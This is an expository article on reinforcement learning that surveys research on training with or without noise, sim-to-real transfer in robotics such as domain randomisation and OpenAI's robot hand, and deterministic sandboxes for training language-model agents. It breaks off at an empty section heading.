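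Training on more varied cases can also improve performance instead of lowering it. In a harder version of CoinRun with coins scattered across platforms, the average training score fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 16.0 with an unlimited supply. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues found that training scores rose with more levels in many Procgen games. They attribute this to the mix of easy and hard levels, which acts as a curriculum once the agent learns skills that carry over between levels. Packer and colleagues found that agents trained on varied physics sometimes did better on the standard version than agents trained only on that version.

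The number of cases an agent needs also depends on what its designer builds in. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) points out that generalising from a few cases is impossible without some structure or prior knowledge. In the maze study by Zhang and colleagues, agents with convolutional networks scored 2.0 on new mazes after training on 1,000, while agents with fully connected networks scored 1.6. Convolutional networks apply the same filters everywhere in the picture, which suits a game where a diamond is worth the same wherever it lies.

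Some varied training cases are also more useful than others. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) tested agents on hand-designed levels of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Agents trained on randomly drawn levels solved none of twelve of these levels. Agents trained with PLR, a method that returns to the levels where the agent seems to have most left to learn, solved ten of the twelve at least some of the time. Agents trained with ACCEL, which also makes small changes to those levels, solved eleven, six of them in more than 80% of attempts. The random levels were varied, but training on them evidently did not teach agents how to solve the designed ones.

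## When does training without noise work better?

Noise in training can stop an agent from memorising and can teach it to recover from mistakes, but it also makes a task harder to learn. In a noisy game, an agent that finds a good sequence of moves by chance may not be able to repeat it, and it needs many attempts to tell a good move from a lucky one. In a deterministic simulator, an agent can repeat a success by making the same moves. Some researchers have therefore argued for leaving the noise out, at least at the start of training.

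### Getting back to where the search left off

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an explorer collects keys and treasure in a maze of rooms. The player may need hundreds of precise actions between rewards, so random play scores almost nothing. Most learning algorithms explore by mixing random actions into their current policy, which makes it hard to return to a distant room they have already found. If a room is 100 precise actions away and 5% of the agent's actions go wrong, the agent gets back there less than 1% of the time (0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006).

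Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, split the problem into two phases. The first searches a deterministic copy of the game:

1. Choose a place from an archive of places the search has reached. The archive groups similar-looking moments of the game into one "cell" by shrinking the screen to a grey picture of 11 by 8 pixels.
2. Return to that cell exactly, with no random actions on the way.
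3. Explore from there with 100 random actions, repeating the previous action 95% of the time.
4. Add any new cells to the archive, with the list of actions that led to each. If the search has found a higher-scoring or shorter route to a known cell, keep that one instead.

This phase of Go-Explore doesn't train a neural network. Like the Brute, it produces fixed lists of actions, but it groups together histories that lead to similar screens, whereas the Brute treats each history as a separate state.

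Step 2 relies on determinism when the search replays stored actions. The search can also restore a saved copy of the emulator's state. According to Lehman, Clune and Stanley (2018), in *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*, the search solved the first level 45 times faster when it restored states than when it replayed actions. In 100 runs of 1.2 billion frames each, it solved the first level 57 times and reached a mean score of 57,439.

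### Training a policy to repeat the solution under noise

A list of actions fails as soon as the game becomes noisy, so the second phase turns it into a policy that chooses actions based on the screen. Ecoffet and colleagues added sticky actions and a random delay before play began. They started the agent near the end of a recorded solution and trained it with PPO until it scored at least as well from there as the recording did. They then moved the starting point a little earlier and repeated the training until the agent was starting from the beginning of the game. The agent was rewarded only for its score and did not have to copy the recording.

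With a single recording, this worked in 40% of attempts. With ten recordings from different searches, it worked in all five attempts, because the agent only had to match one of them. The final policies averaged 43,763 points under noise, compared with 34,900 for human experts.

The drop from 57,439 to 43,763 does not measure the effect of noise, because before the second phase the researchers removed solutions that exploited a bug. The bug keeps the player in a treasure room where gems worth 1,000 points keep appearing, and the highest-scoring solution exploited it in 51 of the 57 searches that solved the first level. In another experiment, the researchers defined the cells by the player's position, room, level and keys, and the score rose from a mean of 148,220 in the search to 666,474 under noise. The policies trained on recordings of only the first three levels but solved about 50 on average,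 since the later levels are nearly identical to the third.

The second phase needed a lot of training, 4.35 billion frames on average, and did not always work. In Pitfall, another exploration game, the search found solutions worth about 70,000 points using hand-coded information about the player's position, but no policy learned to repeat them in full. Training did work on recordings of up to half the length, and the resulting policies averaged 59,494 points. Ecoffet and colleagues suspect the cause is rooms that look alike but call for different actions. Such rooms don't affect a fixed list of actions, which ignores the screen, but a policy that reacts to the screen has to remember which room it is in.

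### Does the noise have to be there throughout?

The announcement of Go-Explore in November 2018 started an argument about what counts as solving a game. At first, the only noise in the tests was a random wait of up to 30 moves at the start, and the policies scored more than 21,000 points on Pitfall. A week later, Lehman and colleagues tested the same policies with sticky actions, and the average score was 4,655. When they added sticky actions to the second phase of training, which follows the search, the average rose to 20,527. The policies therefore needed noise in training to score well with sticky actions, but it was enough to add it after the search.

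Critics also objected that the search relied on a deterministic game that could be restored at will, which competing algorithms had not used. In reply, Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish two types of problem. In one, only the finished policy has to cope with randomness. For example, if a robot trains in a simulator and then looks for survivors after a disaster, it doesn't matter whether its early training was deterministic. In the other, the agent also has to learn amid randomness, as when a robot must learn in the physical world because no good simulator exists. They suggest a benchmark for each type and limit their 2019 claims to the first.

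Two years later, in *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) tested a version for the second type. They trained a policy to travel to whichever cell the search chose, so the search no longer needed to restore saved states. The policy learned to follow the best known route one cell at a time, both by trial and error and from its own rare successes. With the hand-coded information, it averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 on Pitfall. The best earlier algorithms they counted had reached 11,618 and 0.

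The 2021 version of the two-phase method scored far higher with the same kind of information, at 1,731,645 and 102,571. The gap doesn't cleanly measure the benefit of determinism, because the other version was still improving when its training ended. The other version's results do show that the main idea, returning to a place before exploring from it, works without a deterministic simulator.

### When noise changes the best plan

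A search without noise can settle on a plan that only works without noise. Suppose an archer can shoot at either of two targets. One has a radius of 1 and pays 100 points, and the other has a radius of 5 and pays 50. Wind pushes each arrow off by a random amount, with a Gaussian error of standard deviation σ in both the horizontal and vertical directions. An arrow aimed at the centre of a target of radius r then hits it with probability

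1 − exp(−r²/2σ²).

Multiplying by the points gives the average score per arrow.

| Wind, σ | Small target, 100 points | Large target, 50 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 86 | 50 |
| 0.85 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 39 | 50 |
| 2 | 12 | 48 |

The small target is better when σ is below about 0.85, and the large one is better above that. A search in still air always chooses the small target, however thorough it is.

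The second phase of Go-Explore might not correct this. It moves the starting point back only when the agent matches the recorded score, and at σ = 2 an archer who starts just before the shot scores 100 only 12% of the time. Training might never start earlier than the last step of the recording, although a different plan would score four times as much.

Ecoffet and colleagues describe the same weakness as the "busy-highway problem". An agent must cross a road, either by running through traffic or by taking a longer route over a bridge. In a deterministic simulator, the search eventually finds a gap in the traffic that appears every time, and it keeps that route because it is shorter. Once the traffic is random, no policy can cross that way reliably. They suggest giving the second phase more recordings, including some that use the bridge. The 2021 version, which explores by running a policy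 in the noisy environment, should discover early that running across is unreliable.

This seems to have been a minor problem in the Atari experiments. The 2021 paper compares the search's scores with the final scores under noise for 11 difficult games, and the final scores were higher in seven, equal in one and lower in three. The largest proportional drop was in Gravitar, from 13,385 to 7,588. Some of the search's solutions there may have depended on exact timing, but the second phase could also have failed for other reasons. Sticky actions are also a mild kind of noise by design.

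### Learning the strokes indoors

Go-Explore adds noise before it finishes training, but Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024), in *The Indoor-Training Effect*, found that agents can do well in a noisy game without ever training in one. They wrote simple versions of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout and made 60 variations of them. To add noise, they computed the probability of every possible transition and changed each one by a random amount, so that a ghost might occasionally jump to a square it could not normally reach. One group of agents trained in the noisy game and another in the original, and both were tested in the noisy game.

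For each result, the researchers trained 500 agents for 1,000 episodes each. Agents trained in the original game often did better in the noisy test than agents trained with noise. The same happened when the test used ghosts that teleport instead of ordinary ones. The original Pac-Man was not entirely noise-free, because its ghosts already moved at random. Bono compares the effect to learning tennis indoors, where it may be easier to master the shots before dealing with wind (Zewe, 2025, *New training approach could help AI agents perform better in uncertain conditions*).

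If agents trained in the original game score higher in the noisy game than agents trained there, the difference must come from the limits of the second group's training. Let J(π) be the expected return of policy π in the noisy game, and let π\* be the policy with the highest J. By definition, no policy beats π\* in the noisy game, including one trained elsewhere, so the lower-scoring agents have not found π\*.

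Limited training hurts more in a noisy game because each attempt provides less information. Suppose two moves are worth 10 and 8 points on average, and the results of each have a standard deviation of 20. An agent needs about 800 tries of each move for the difference to be twice its standard error. Without noise, one try of each shows which move is better.

Longer training may not solve this either. Bono and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.05, so each new result moves the estimate 5% of the way towards that result. If the rate stays fixed, old results lose influence, and the estimate never becomes more precise than an average of about 39 tries. At that precision, the agent would rank the two moves wrongly about a third of the time, however long it trained. Its scores would level off below the best possible, which could explain why the gap in the experiments persisted until the learning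 curves flattened.

An agent trained in the original game avoids this problem, but it has learned the best moves for a different game. It does better if the best moves are mostly the same in both games. They probably are when ghosts jump at random, since a player can do little to prepare for a jump. They would not be for the archer in a strong wind, or on slippery ice, where the best move between two holes is to steer towards one of them.

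Nearly all the agents used Q-learning or SARSA with a table that stores a separate value for each action in each state. These agents can't apply what they learn in one state to a similar one, so they need a lot of data. The researchers repeated some of the Pac-Man tests with DQN, using 50 agents and 10,000 episodes, and report consistent results. They list deep reinforcement learning and real environments as open questions.

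Their explanation for when the effect occurs also has a problem. For each game, they measured the share of state-action pairs that only one of the two kinds of agent had tried. This share was higher in games where the agents trained with noise did better, which suggests that training in the original game works when it leads to the same situations. This fits the findings on state coverage in earlier sections. They then correlated the share with the reward gap, defined as the score of the agents trained in the original game minus the score of the agents trained with noise. By that definition the correlation should be negative, but they report +0.43 for Pac-Man and +0.26 for Pong. The positive values would make sense if they had subtracted the scores the other way round.

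### Noise that a walker can prepare for

In other experiments, training with noise did help. Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated two-legged walker with PPO for 4 million steps, with and without noise, then tested it at several noise levels. They used four kinds of variation. The first two were random errors in what the walker sensed and in the commands it sent to its joints. The third changed physical conditions such as wind at every step. The fourth set the body's mass, friction, gravity and wind at the start of each episode and then kept them fixed. The table gives average returns over 12 training runs for walkers trained without noise and for those trained at noise level 0.2.

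| What varies | Test at 0.2, trained without | Test at 0.2, trained with | Test at 0.4, trained without | Test at 0.4, trained with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings | 2,522 | 3,036 | 938 | 1,304 |
| Joint commands | 2,096 | 3,044 | 920 | 1,952 |
| Conditions at every step | 3,134 | 3,225 | 2,529 | 2,660 |
| Conditions fixed per episode | 3,229 | 2,985 | 2,462 | 2,468 |

Training with noise in the sensors or the commands clearly helped, even when the test noise was twice as strong as in training. In tests without noise, training with and without noise gave scores within about 2% of each other. Zhao and colleagues found no clear benefit from the other two kinds of variation.

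They also found that noise can make learning harder. Walkers trained with noisy sensors scored 1,424 during training, compared with 3,129 for walkers trained without noise. On some other tasks, learning with noisy sensors could fail completely. A developer who chose walkers by their training scores would have picked the ones that did worse in the noisy tests.

The two studies differ in many ways, so their results don't contradict each other. One plausible reason for the different results is how much an agent can adjust to the noise. A walker whose joints respond unreliably can learn a steadier gait or keep further from the point where it falls, so noise changes the best way to walk. Zhao and colleagues also trained their agents for much longer than the 1,000 episodes in Bono and colleagues' main experiments. Varying both the type of noise and the amount of training would test these explanations,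 but neither study did that.

### Mistaking luck for skill

Randomness causes a more basic problem for agents that learn only from recorded episodes. One popular method, the Decision Transformer, trains a neural network to predict which action the recorded agent took, given the state and the total reward the agent went on to collect. To use the network, a developer specifies a high reward and the agent takes whatever action the network predicts. This is called return conditioning.

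This makes sense in a deterministic environment, but in a stochastic one a high reward may have been luck. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows this with a three-action game. One action always gives 1 point. The other two are gambles that lose points on average. One of these gambles gives 1 point half the time but averages −2.5.

Suppose the recorded agent chose each action a third of the time, and a developer asks for a reward of 1. Every recording of the safe action ended with that reward, and so did half the recordings of this gamble. Among the episodes that paid 1, two-thirds therefore used the safe action and one-third used the gamble. The network learns those proportions, and its average reward is

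(2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × −2.5) ≈ −0.17.

Always choosing the safe action would earn 1. More recordings don't help, because the proportions stay the same. The network has learned correctly what successful episodes looked like, but the losing gambles don't affect which actions it predicts for earning 1 point.

Paster and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, an agent of this kind can reliably reach a goal only if knowing that an episode reached it gives no extra information about how the environment responded to the actions. A total reward usually fails this test, because knowing that a gamble won also tells you that the dice fell well. The average reward for a way of behaving can pass it.

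Their method, ESPER, is based on this idea. It sorts the recorded episodes into groups, and trains the sorting so that the group label doesn't help a second network predict the environment's next state. It then replaces each episode's reward with its group's average and trains the agent on those averages. In the gambling game, winning and losing gambles get the same low average reward.

They also tested ESPER on a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random and the agent earns 1 point for making a 128 tile. ESPER averaged 0.81, compared with 0.57 for return conditioning and 0.70 for CQL, a method that estimates the value of each action. Increasing the data from 5% of the recordings to all 5 million frames did not improve return conditioning.

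Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, object that ESPER doesn't account for random rewards and can blend two very different behaviours that have the same average. They illustrate the underlying problem with a choice between a sure 10 points and a 1% chance of 100. An agent aiming for 100 takes the gamble and averages 1 point.

Their own method trains the agent on a learned summary of each episode's future instead of on its reward. A constraint removes from the summary anything about later rewards or states that the agent could not have known from the history and its own action, so what remains describes the agent's choices. When acting, the method generates many possible summaries, estimates the average reward for each, and follows the one with the highest estimate. It did significantly better than the Decision Transformer in environments with very random rewards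 and transitions.

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) relabels the recorded episodes so that a Decision Transformer stays reliable in games that involve both chance and an opponent. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the ordinary methods find the best policy when the environment is nearly deterministic, or when the developer asks for the reward that the best policy would earn. The second case requires knowing roughly how good the best policy is before training it.

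## Does randomising a simulator make a robot's behaviour hold in the physical world?

Robots do most of their learning in simulators, but no simulator copies the world exactly, so a policy usually does worse on the real robot than it did in training. Roboticists call this drop in performance the sim-to-real gap.

The gap between performance in simulation and in the physical world can be large even when the task stays the same. In *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues (2026) had an agent that learned Atari games in simulation play them through a camera and an emulated keyboard. They reported a performance drop equal to 1,160% of the human level. An agent trained directly on the physical set-up reached about 49% of the human level after 10 million steps.

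Domain randomisation is one of the most widely used remedies for the gap between simulation and the physical world. It varies the simulator's physics and appearance during training, so that the policy has to work under a range of conditions.

### Errors that don't average out

Suppose a policy π would earn an average return of J(π) on the real robot but J(π) + e(π) in training, where e(π) is the error caused by the simulator's faults. Random sensor noise averages out over many episodes, but e(π) does not, because it comes from faults such as a wrong friction value, which stay the same in every episode.

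Training then favours policies that the simulator scores too highly. If 1,000 policies would all score 50 on the real robot, and the simulator's errors in their scores follow a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 5, the highest simulated score will be about 66 on average. The policy with that score will still get 50 on the robot.

If each policy trained in 25 simulators with independent errors, the standard deviation of its average error would fall to 1, and the best simulated score would be about 53. This is the statistical case for randomising, but averaging only reduces errors that differ between the simulators. If every simulator left out the same physical effect, averaging would not reduce the resulting error.

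### Too little noise and too much

Roboticists saw both problems on real machines in the 1990s. In *Noise and the reality gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) evolved small neural networks in simulation to control a Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 centimetres across. They built the simulator from measurements of the real robot and set the simulated sensor and motor noise to zero, to the measured level, or to twice that level.

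At each noise level, they ran the evolution five times for each of two tasks, avoiding obstacles and approaching a lamp. They copied the resulting networks to the real robot and gave each two scores out of 10 by eye, one for the quality of the behaviour in simulation and one for how closely the real behaviour matched it.

| Noise in the simulator | Obstacles, quality | Obstacles, match with reality | Lamp, quality | Lamp, match with reality |
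|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Twice as much | 4.8 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 5.4 |

The measured noise level scored best in every column. The scores are subjective and based on five runs each, so the smaller differences mean little, but the individual failures show what went wrong.

One network that evolved without noise made the simulated robot turn exactly 90 degrees every time, and the robot circled the room repeatedly without a collision. The real robot's turns were never exactly 90 degrees, so it drifted off this circuit. It hit things because the network did not use the sensors on one side.

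A network that evolved with doubled noise failed in the opposite way, because it relied on more noise than the real sensors produced. Each of its two light sensors drove the wheel on the other side. When the robot faced the lamp squarely, both sensors were lit too weakly to drive the wheels. In the simulator, the extra noise occasionally pushed both readings over the threshold, and the robot moved forward. The real robot jittered from side to side, made little progress and sometimes backed into the rear wall.

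### Changing the world between trials

Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, blamed the second failure on the extra noise being present in every trial, so that a controller could depend on it just as the other controller depended on exact right angles. He recommended varying the simulator, including the amount of noise, from one trial to the next.

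A simulator feature that models something real, such as how the wheels respond to the motors, should vary slightly, so that controllers learn to tolerate errors in it. A feature that exists only because the program needs a value there should vary so much that no controller can score reliably by using it.

Jakobi tested this with a simulator of about 300 lines of code. A Khepera robot had to drive down a corridor, pass a light on one side, and turn towards that side at a T-junction. Instead of modelling the junction, the program moved the simulated robot from one straight corridor into the middle of another, which put a solid wall behind it where the real maze has an opening.

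To stop controllers from using that wall, Jakobi made the sensor readings from it high in some trials, low in others, and random in the rest. He also varied the corridors' width between 13 and 23 centimetres. Controllers that scored reliably in this crude simulator were very robust in the real maze. He warned, though, that with too much variation no reliable controller would evolve.

### Domain randomisation, step by step

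Current methods apply the same idea to much larger networks. A typical procedure is:

1. Build a simulator and adjust it to match measurements of the robot.
2. List the quantities that may still be wrong, such as friction, masses, motor strength, delays and lighting, and choose a range for each.
3. At the start of every episode, draw a value for each quantity and keep it until the episode ends.
4. Train one policy on all the episodes, so that it earns the highest average return over the sampled worlds.
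5. Give the policy a memory, usually a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next.
6. Run the policy on the real robot with no further training.

The policy doesn't receive the values drawn in step 3, but if it has memory, it can infer them from the effects of its actions. If it pushes a box and the box barely moves, it can push harder the next time. A policy without memory has to repeat its first push, whatever the box weighs. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that learn, similarly notes that a camera shows a real object's shape but leaves its mass and friction uncertain, and that a small push can reveal how the object responds.

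Designers usually also add noise that changes at every step, which prepares a policy for a different sort of error. Suppose a camera misjudges a cube's position by about 5 millimetres. If the error is random at each step, a policy can reduce it to about 1 millimetre by averaging 25 readings. If the camera is slightly out of place, all 25 readings have the same error, and averaging doesn't reduce it. The policy has to detect the offset in some other way, for example from the fingers touching the cube sooner than expected.

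A policy trained with step-by-step noise therefore learns to smooth its readings and keep a safety margin, while one trained with values drawn once per episode learns to find a constant error and correct for it. A wrong friction value in the simulator is a constant error, so training with step-by-step noise alone prepares a policy poorly for it.

### OpenAI's robot hand

The best-known demonstration came from OpenAI. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained a policy with memory to control a five-fingered robot hand, entirely in simulation and with both sorts of noise. The team had spent months manually tuning the randomisation ranges in an earlier project, so this time they automated the tuning.

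Training starts in a single simulated world that matches the measurements. The program repeatedly picks one parameter, sets it to one end of its current range, draws the others at random from their ranges, and counts how many goals the policy reaches. If the average over many such tests is above an upper threshold, the program moves that end of the range outwards, and if it is below a lower threshold, the program moves it back in.

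The team compared policies on a simpler task than the cube, turning a block to one target orientation after another. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, ran out of time or reached 50 targets. The table gives the average number of targets reached in 500 simulated trials and in ten real ones.

| Ranges | Simulation | Real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen manually | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, early in training | 21.0 | 1.4 |
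| Automatic, same training time as manual | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, widest ranges and longest training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The first and third policies differed only in their ranges, so the ranges account for the difference between 2.7 and 13.3. That difference did not appear in their simulated scores. The last policy had more training as well as wider ranges, so its 32.0 doesn't measure the effect of the ranges alone.

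Randomising the pictures mattered even more for the network that estimated the cube's position from cameras. Without randomisation, its orientation estimates were off by about 4 degrees on simulated pictures and 129 degrees on real ones. With randomisation, the errors were 6.5 and 7.8 degrees.

The finished system solved a Rubik's cube after roughly 13,000 years of simulated practice. A standard program worked out which faces to turn, and the policy controlled the fingers.

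### What the theory assumes

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, proved limits on the sim-to-real gap, which they define as the difference between a policy's return in the real world and the return of the best possible policy there. A policy that does as well in reality as in simulation can therefore still have a gap.

Suppose the simulator can produce M different worlds, all equally likely, and some policy has a gap of at most C in every one of them. Such a policy might experiment until it knows which world it is in and then act accordingly. Domain randomisation yields the policy with the highest average return, so that policy's average gap is also at most C. Because gaps can't be negative, its gap in any single world, including the real one, is at most M × C.

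Chen and colleagues show that C needs to grow only about as fast as √H, where H is the number of steps in the task. If the task becomes 100 times as long, the limit on the total loss grows about tenfold, so the limit on the loss per step falls to about a tenth.

The proof needs several assumptions:

- The real world is one of the worlds the simulator can produce.
- The robot can get from any state to any other within a limited number of steps, on average. A hand that has dropped its cube can't do this. Without this assumption, the loss can grow in proportion to the length of the task.
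- Training finds the best policy for the randomised worlds, and that policy has a memory. Without memory, the loss can also grow in proportion to the task's length.

The first assumption is the hardest to meet, because a simulator that leaves out an effect, such as slack in a gear, can't match the real world at any setting.

When parameters vary continuously, no sampled world will match the real one exactly, so some share ν of the sampled worlds has to be close to it, and the policy has to perform similarly in all the close ones. The upper limit on the loss is then roughly C/ν, plus a small term for the remaining mismatch. Doubling the ranges of ten independent parameters cuts ν by a factor of about 1,000 and raises the limit by the same factor, though the actual loss may be far smaller. Certifying a particular robot takes measurements of the real system, because these limits are too loose.

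### The price of wide ranges

A simple example shows how wide randomisation ranges affect the policy. A wheeled robot slides off a bend when its speed exceeds √(μgr), where μ is the friction coefficient of the floor, g is 9.8 metres per second squared and r is the radius of the bend. In this example, the radius is 1 metre and the real friction coefficient is 0.5, so the real speed limit is 2.21 metres per second. The designer estimates the coefficient at 0.6. The policy has no memory and learns the highest speed that is safe on every floor it trained on.

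| Friction in training | Speed learned (m/s) | Result on the real floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 only | 2.42 | Slides off |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 2.42 | Slides off |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 1.98 | Stays on, 11% below the limit |
| 0.1 to 1.1 | 0.99 | Stays on, 55% below the limit |

Randomising the simulator's friction helps only if the range includes the friction of the real floor, and a range that is much too wide makes the robot drive very slowly. A policy with memory could recover some of the lost speed by braking once on the straight to measure the wheels' grip.

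Wide ranges also slow down learning. When Akkaya and colleagues trained policies from scratch with fixed ranges, wider ranges took longer to train. Widening the ranges gradually was much faster. They suspect that a hard enough task with wide enough ranges would be impossible to learn from scratch, because the policy would succeed too rarely to get enough reward to learn from.

The alternative is to measure the real system and make the simulator more accurate, so that narrower randomisation ranges are enough. Akkaya and colleagues did this too. They sent the same commands to the real and simulated hands, saw that the joints moved differently, and added tendons and pulleys to the simulated fingers, which improved performance significantly.

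A fitted simulator can go out of date when the robot changes. A policy from OpenAI's earlier project averaged 18.8 block targets on the real hand, but 4.0 when the team ran it again after modifying the hardware. Gao and colleagues add that a robot's task, surroundings and body can all change together, which makes it hard to tell what the robot needs to adapt to.

### A boat and two vehicles

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception*, Batista, Aravecchia and Pradalier (2026) combined a fitted simulator with modest randomisation to train a policy to steer a small twin-hulled boat over floating waste, and tested it in the field. They measured the force of the boat's thrusters and kept the drag of the water fixed at their estimates. During training, they varied the sensor errors, the thrust, the boat's centre of mass, and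 pushes from wind and currents. Training took about ten minutes on one graphics card.

They then tested 15 target positions under 14 conditions, on the water and in a second simulator. A trial counted as a success if the boat came within 15 centimetres of the target on its first approach. The real boat succeeded every time in 11 of the 14 conditions. These included an off-centre load of 5.2 kilograms, which raised the boat's energy use by over a quarter, and large errors in the reported position of the target. When one thruster received only half of each command, the boat missed one target.

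The other two conditions tested a policy trained in a simulator with a deliberate omission. The boat's electronics limit how quickly the thruster command can change, so going from full reverse to full forward takes up to two seconds. Batista and colleagues left this limit out of the simulator but otherwise trained the policy in the same way. Randomising everything else did not make up for the omission. On the water, the policy swung the boat from side to side, used about twice as much energy and reached only 11 of the 15 targets. With an added delay of a tenth of a second in the position estimate, it reached nine, although the same delay had not reduced the number of targets the main policy reached.

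Randomisation worked poorly in another 2026 test. In *IDEA*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained policies in simulation to drive two small vehicles to their goals without colliding, then ran each method ten times on each of four real courses. On an open floor, the policy trained with randomised physics collided in two runs and ran out of time in five. In a maze, it collided in five runs and ran out of time in the other five.

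The vehicles moved less far than the simulator predicted, covering 13.4 centimetres on average in a full step forward instead of 20. Liu and colleagues' own method avoids this problem by letting the policy choose only among a few standard moves, such as a full step forward. A controller on each vehicle then measures the motion and corrects it until the move is complete. With this method, full steps covered 19.4 centimetres, no vehicles collided, and at most two runs in ten ran out of time on any course.

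This comparison comes from a paper that proposes a rival to domain randomisation. Its vehicles also waited for each other before every move, which may have prevented some collisions. The randomised policy fell short by about a third both forwards and backwards. A wider range for motor strength might have covered such a regular error, so the choice of ranges may be partly to blame. Liu and colleagues instead attribute the error to effects that the simulator has no parameters for. They also tested two methods that infer the physics from the robot's recent history, much as a policy with memory does. Full steps forward under these methods covered only 14 to 14.5 centimetres, and the methods failed in 30% to 60% of the runs, depending on the course.

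## Should language-model agents be trained in deterministic or varied software environments?

A language-model agent is a language model that runs commands, edits files and calls tools such as a search engine, reading each result before choosing its next step. Developers train these agents in copies of the software the agents will use, so a version of the sim-to-real gap also arises here. Developers have more control than roboticists because they can copy software exactly, which isn't possible with a physical surface such as a floor.

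### Training in a sandbox

The copy runs in a sandbox, an isolated computer where mistakes do no harm. The developer adds a task, such as fixing a bug or finding a product, and a program that checks the result, for example by running tests on the repaired code. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a large set-up of this kind, with containers for running code, terminal sessions that keep their state between commands, and virtual machines running Ubuntu, macOS and Android.

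A popular method called GRPO turns the checker's scores into training, as Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*. The agent attempts one task several times. Every action in an attempt then gets the same number, its advantage:

A = (R − average R in the group) / (standard deviation of R in the group),

where R is the attempt's score. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If success scores 1 and failure 0, and the agent succeeds in six of eight attempts, each action in a successful attempt gets about +0.58 and each action in a failed one gets −1.73.

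Suppose one of the two failures happened only because a tool timed out. Training would still discourage every step of that attempt, including the good ones. If all eight attempts run in identical sandboxes, the differences in score come from the agent's choices. This is the main reason developers want repeatable environments. Such environments also make debugging easier, because a developer can replay a failure and change one thing at a time.

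### Where chance enters

A language model usually draws each word from a probability distribution, so eight attempts at a task differ even in a deterministic sandbox. GRPO depends on these differences because it learns by comparing the attempts' scores, and identical attempts would all score the same.

The environment is also a source of randomness. Ding and Wang (2026) note in *Grounded Scaling* that search engines shuffle their top results, websites personalise pages and test different versions, and services limit how often a program may call them. Tools also fail or time out. In training for customer service, a second language model may play the customer, and its replies vary. Even a simple program's results change between runs if it records the time of day. In the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), the examples of deterministic environments are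 mostly puzzles, such as mazes and moving blocks.

A developer can remove much of this chance by restoring the sandbox from a snapshot, saving copies of web pages and fixing the clock. The developer can still vary the disturbances between tasks, such as which tool call will fail, by using a seed to draw them for each task. Reusing that draw for every attempt in the group keeps the attempts comparable. This is Ng and Jordan's technique of fixing the random numbers before the episode begins.

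### Six steps at 90% each

Ding and Wang argue that agents need deterministic environments. In their example, an agent buying goods for a company finds suppliers, compares prices, asks about customisation, negotiates, pays, and checks the delivery. If the environment handles each step correctly with probability δ, and the steps are independent, the agent completes k steps with probability δᵏ. At δ = 0.9, it completes all six steps 53% of the time, and at δ = 0.8 only 26%.

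The arithmetic is correct, but δ measures whether a response is right when checked against an independent source, such as the actual stock in a warehouse, not whether the system is deterministic. Ding and Wang note that a system that always returns the same wrong answer has δ = 0, while one whose answers vary can have a high δ.

This difference matters once the agent can retry. The table shows the chance of completing all six steps when each step works 90% of the time on average, under different assumptions about the failures.

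| How the failures occur | Chance of completing six steps |
|---|---|
| Independently, with one try per step | 53% |
| Independently, with up to two tries per step | 94% |
| Independently, with up to three tries per step | 99% |
| Together, so that one session in ten fails completely | 90% |
| As fixed errors that recur on every try | 53% |

The second and third rows assume that the agent notices when a response is wrong. Ding and Wang reply that cost, delays and rate limits allow few retries, but one extra try per step is enough to remove most of the problem. The last row covers a strictly deterministic environment that gives some wrong answers. If the site lists an out-of-date price, asking again gives the same price.

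They also claim that improving the environment brings exponential gains, while improving the model brings at most linear gains. Their formula doesn't support this. If the agent handles each step correctly with probability q, the chance of success over k steps is (δq)ᵏ, so δ and q affect it equally. With both at 0.9, the agent completes six steps 28% of the time, and raising either to 1 increases this to 53%.

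The 53% figure describes an agent at work, not what it learned in training. Ding and Wang's formal result on training shows a much milder effect. If a share δ of the training samples is useful, a developer needs 1/δ times as many, which is 11% more at δ = 0.9. The proof assumes that the developer discards samples with wrong responses, so it does not cover the possibility that an agent learns from them how to recover.

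The paper reports no experiments but proposes one on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks for agents. A program would replace up to 30% of the tools' correct responses with plausible wrong ones. At 30%, the formula predicts that success on six-step tasks would fall from 100% to 12%. Ding and Wang say they will drop their argument if success doesn't depend on δ. They work at Alibaba, which runs wholesale and retail trading platforms, and they recommend commercial platforms of this kind as environments.

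Their proposal is still reasonable as advice to the owners of such platforms, because an agent trained in a dependable sandbox would suit a dependable platform. But Ding and Wang put δ at 0.6 to 0.8 for today's major business interfaces, so an agent deployed now will encounter many failures.

### Practising on faulty tools

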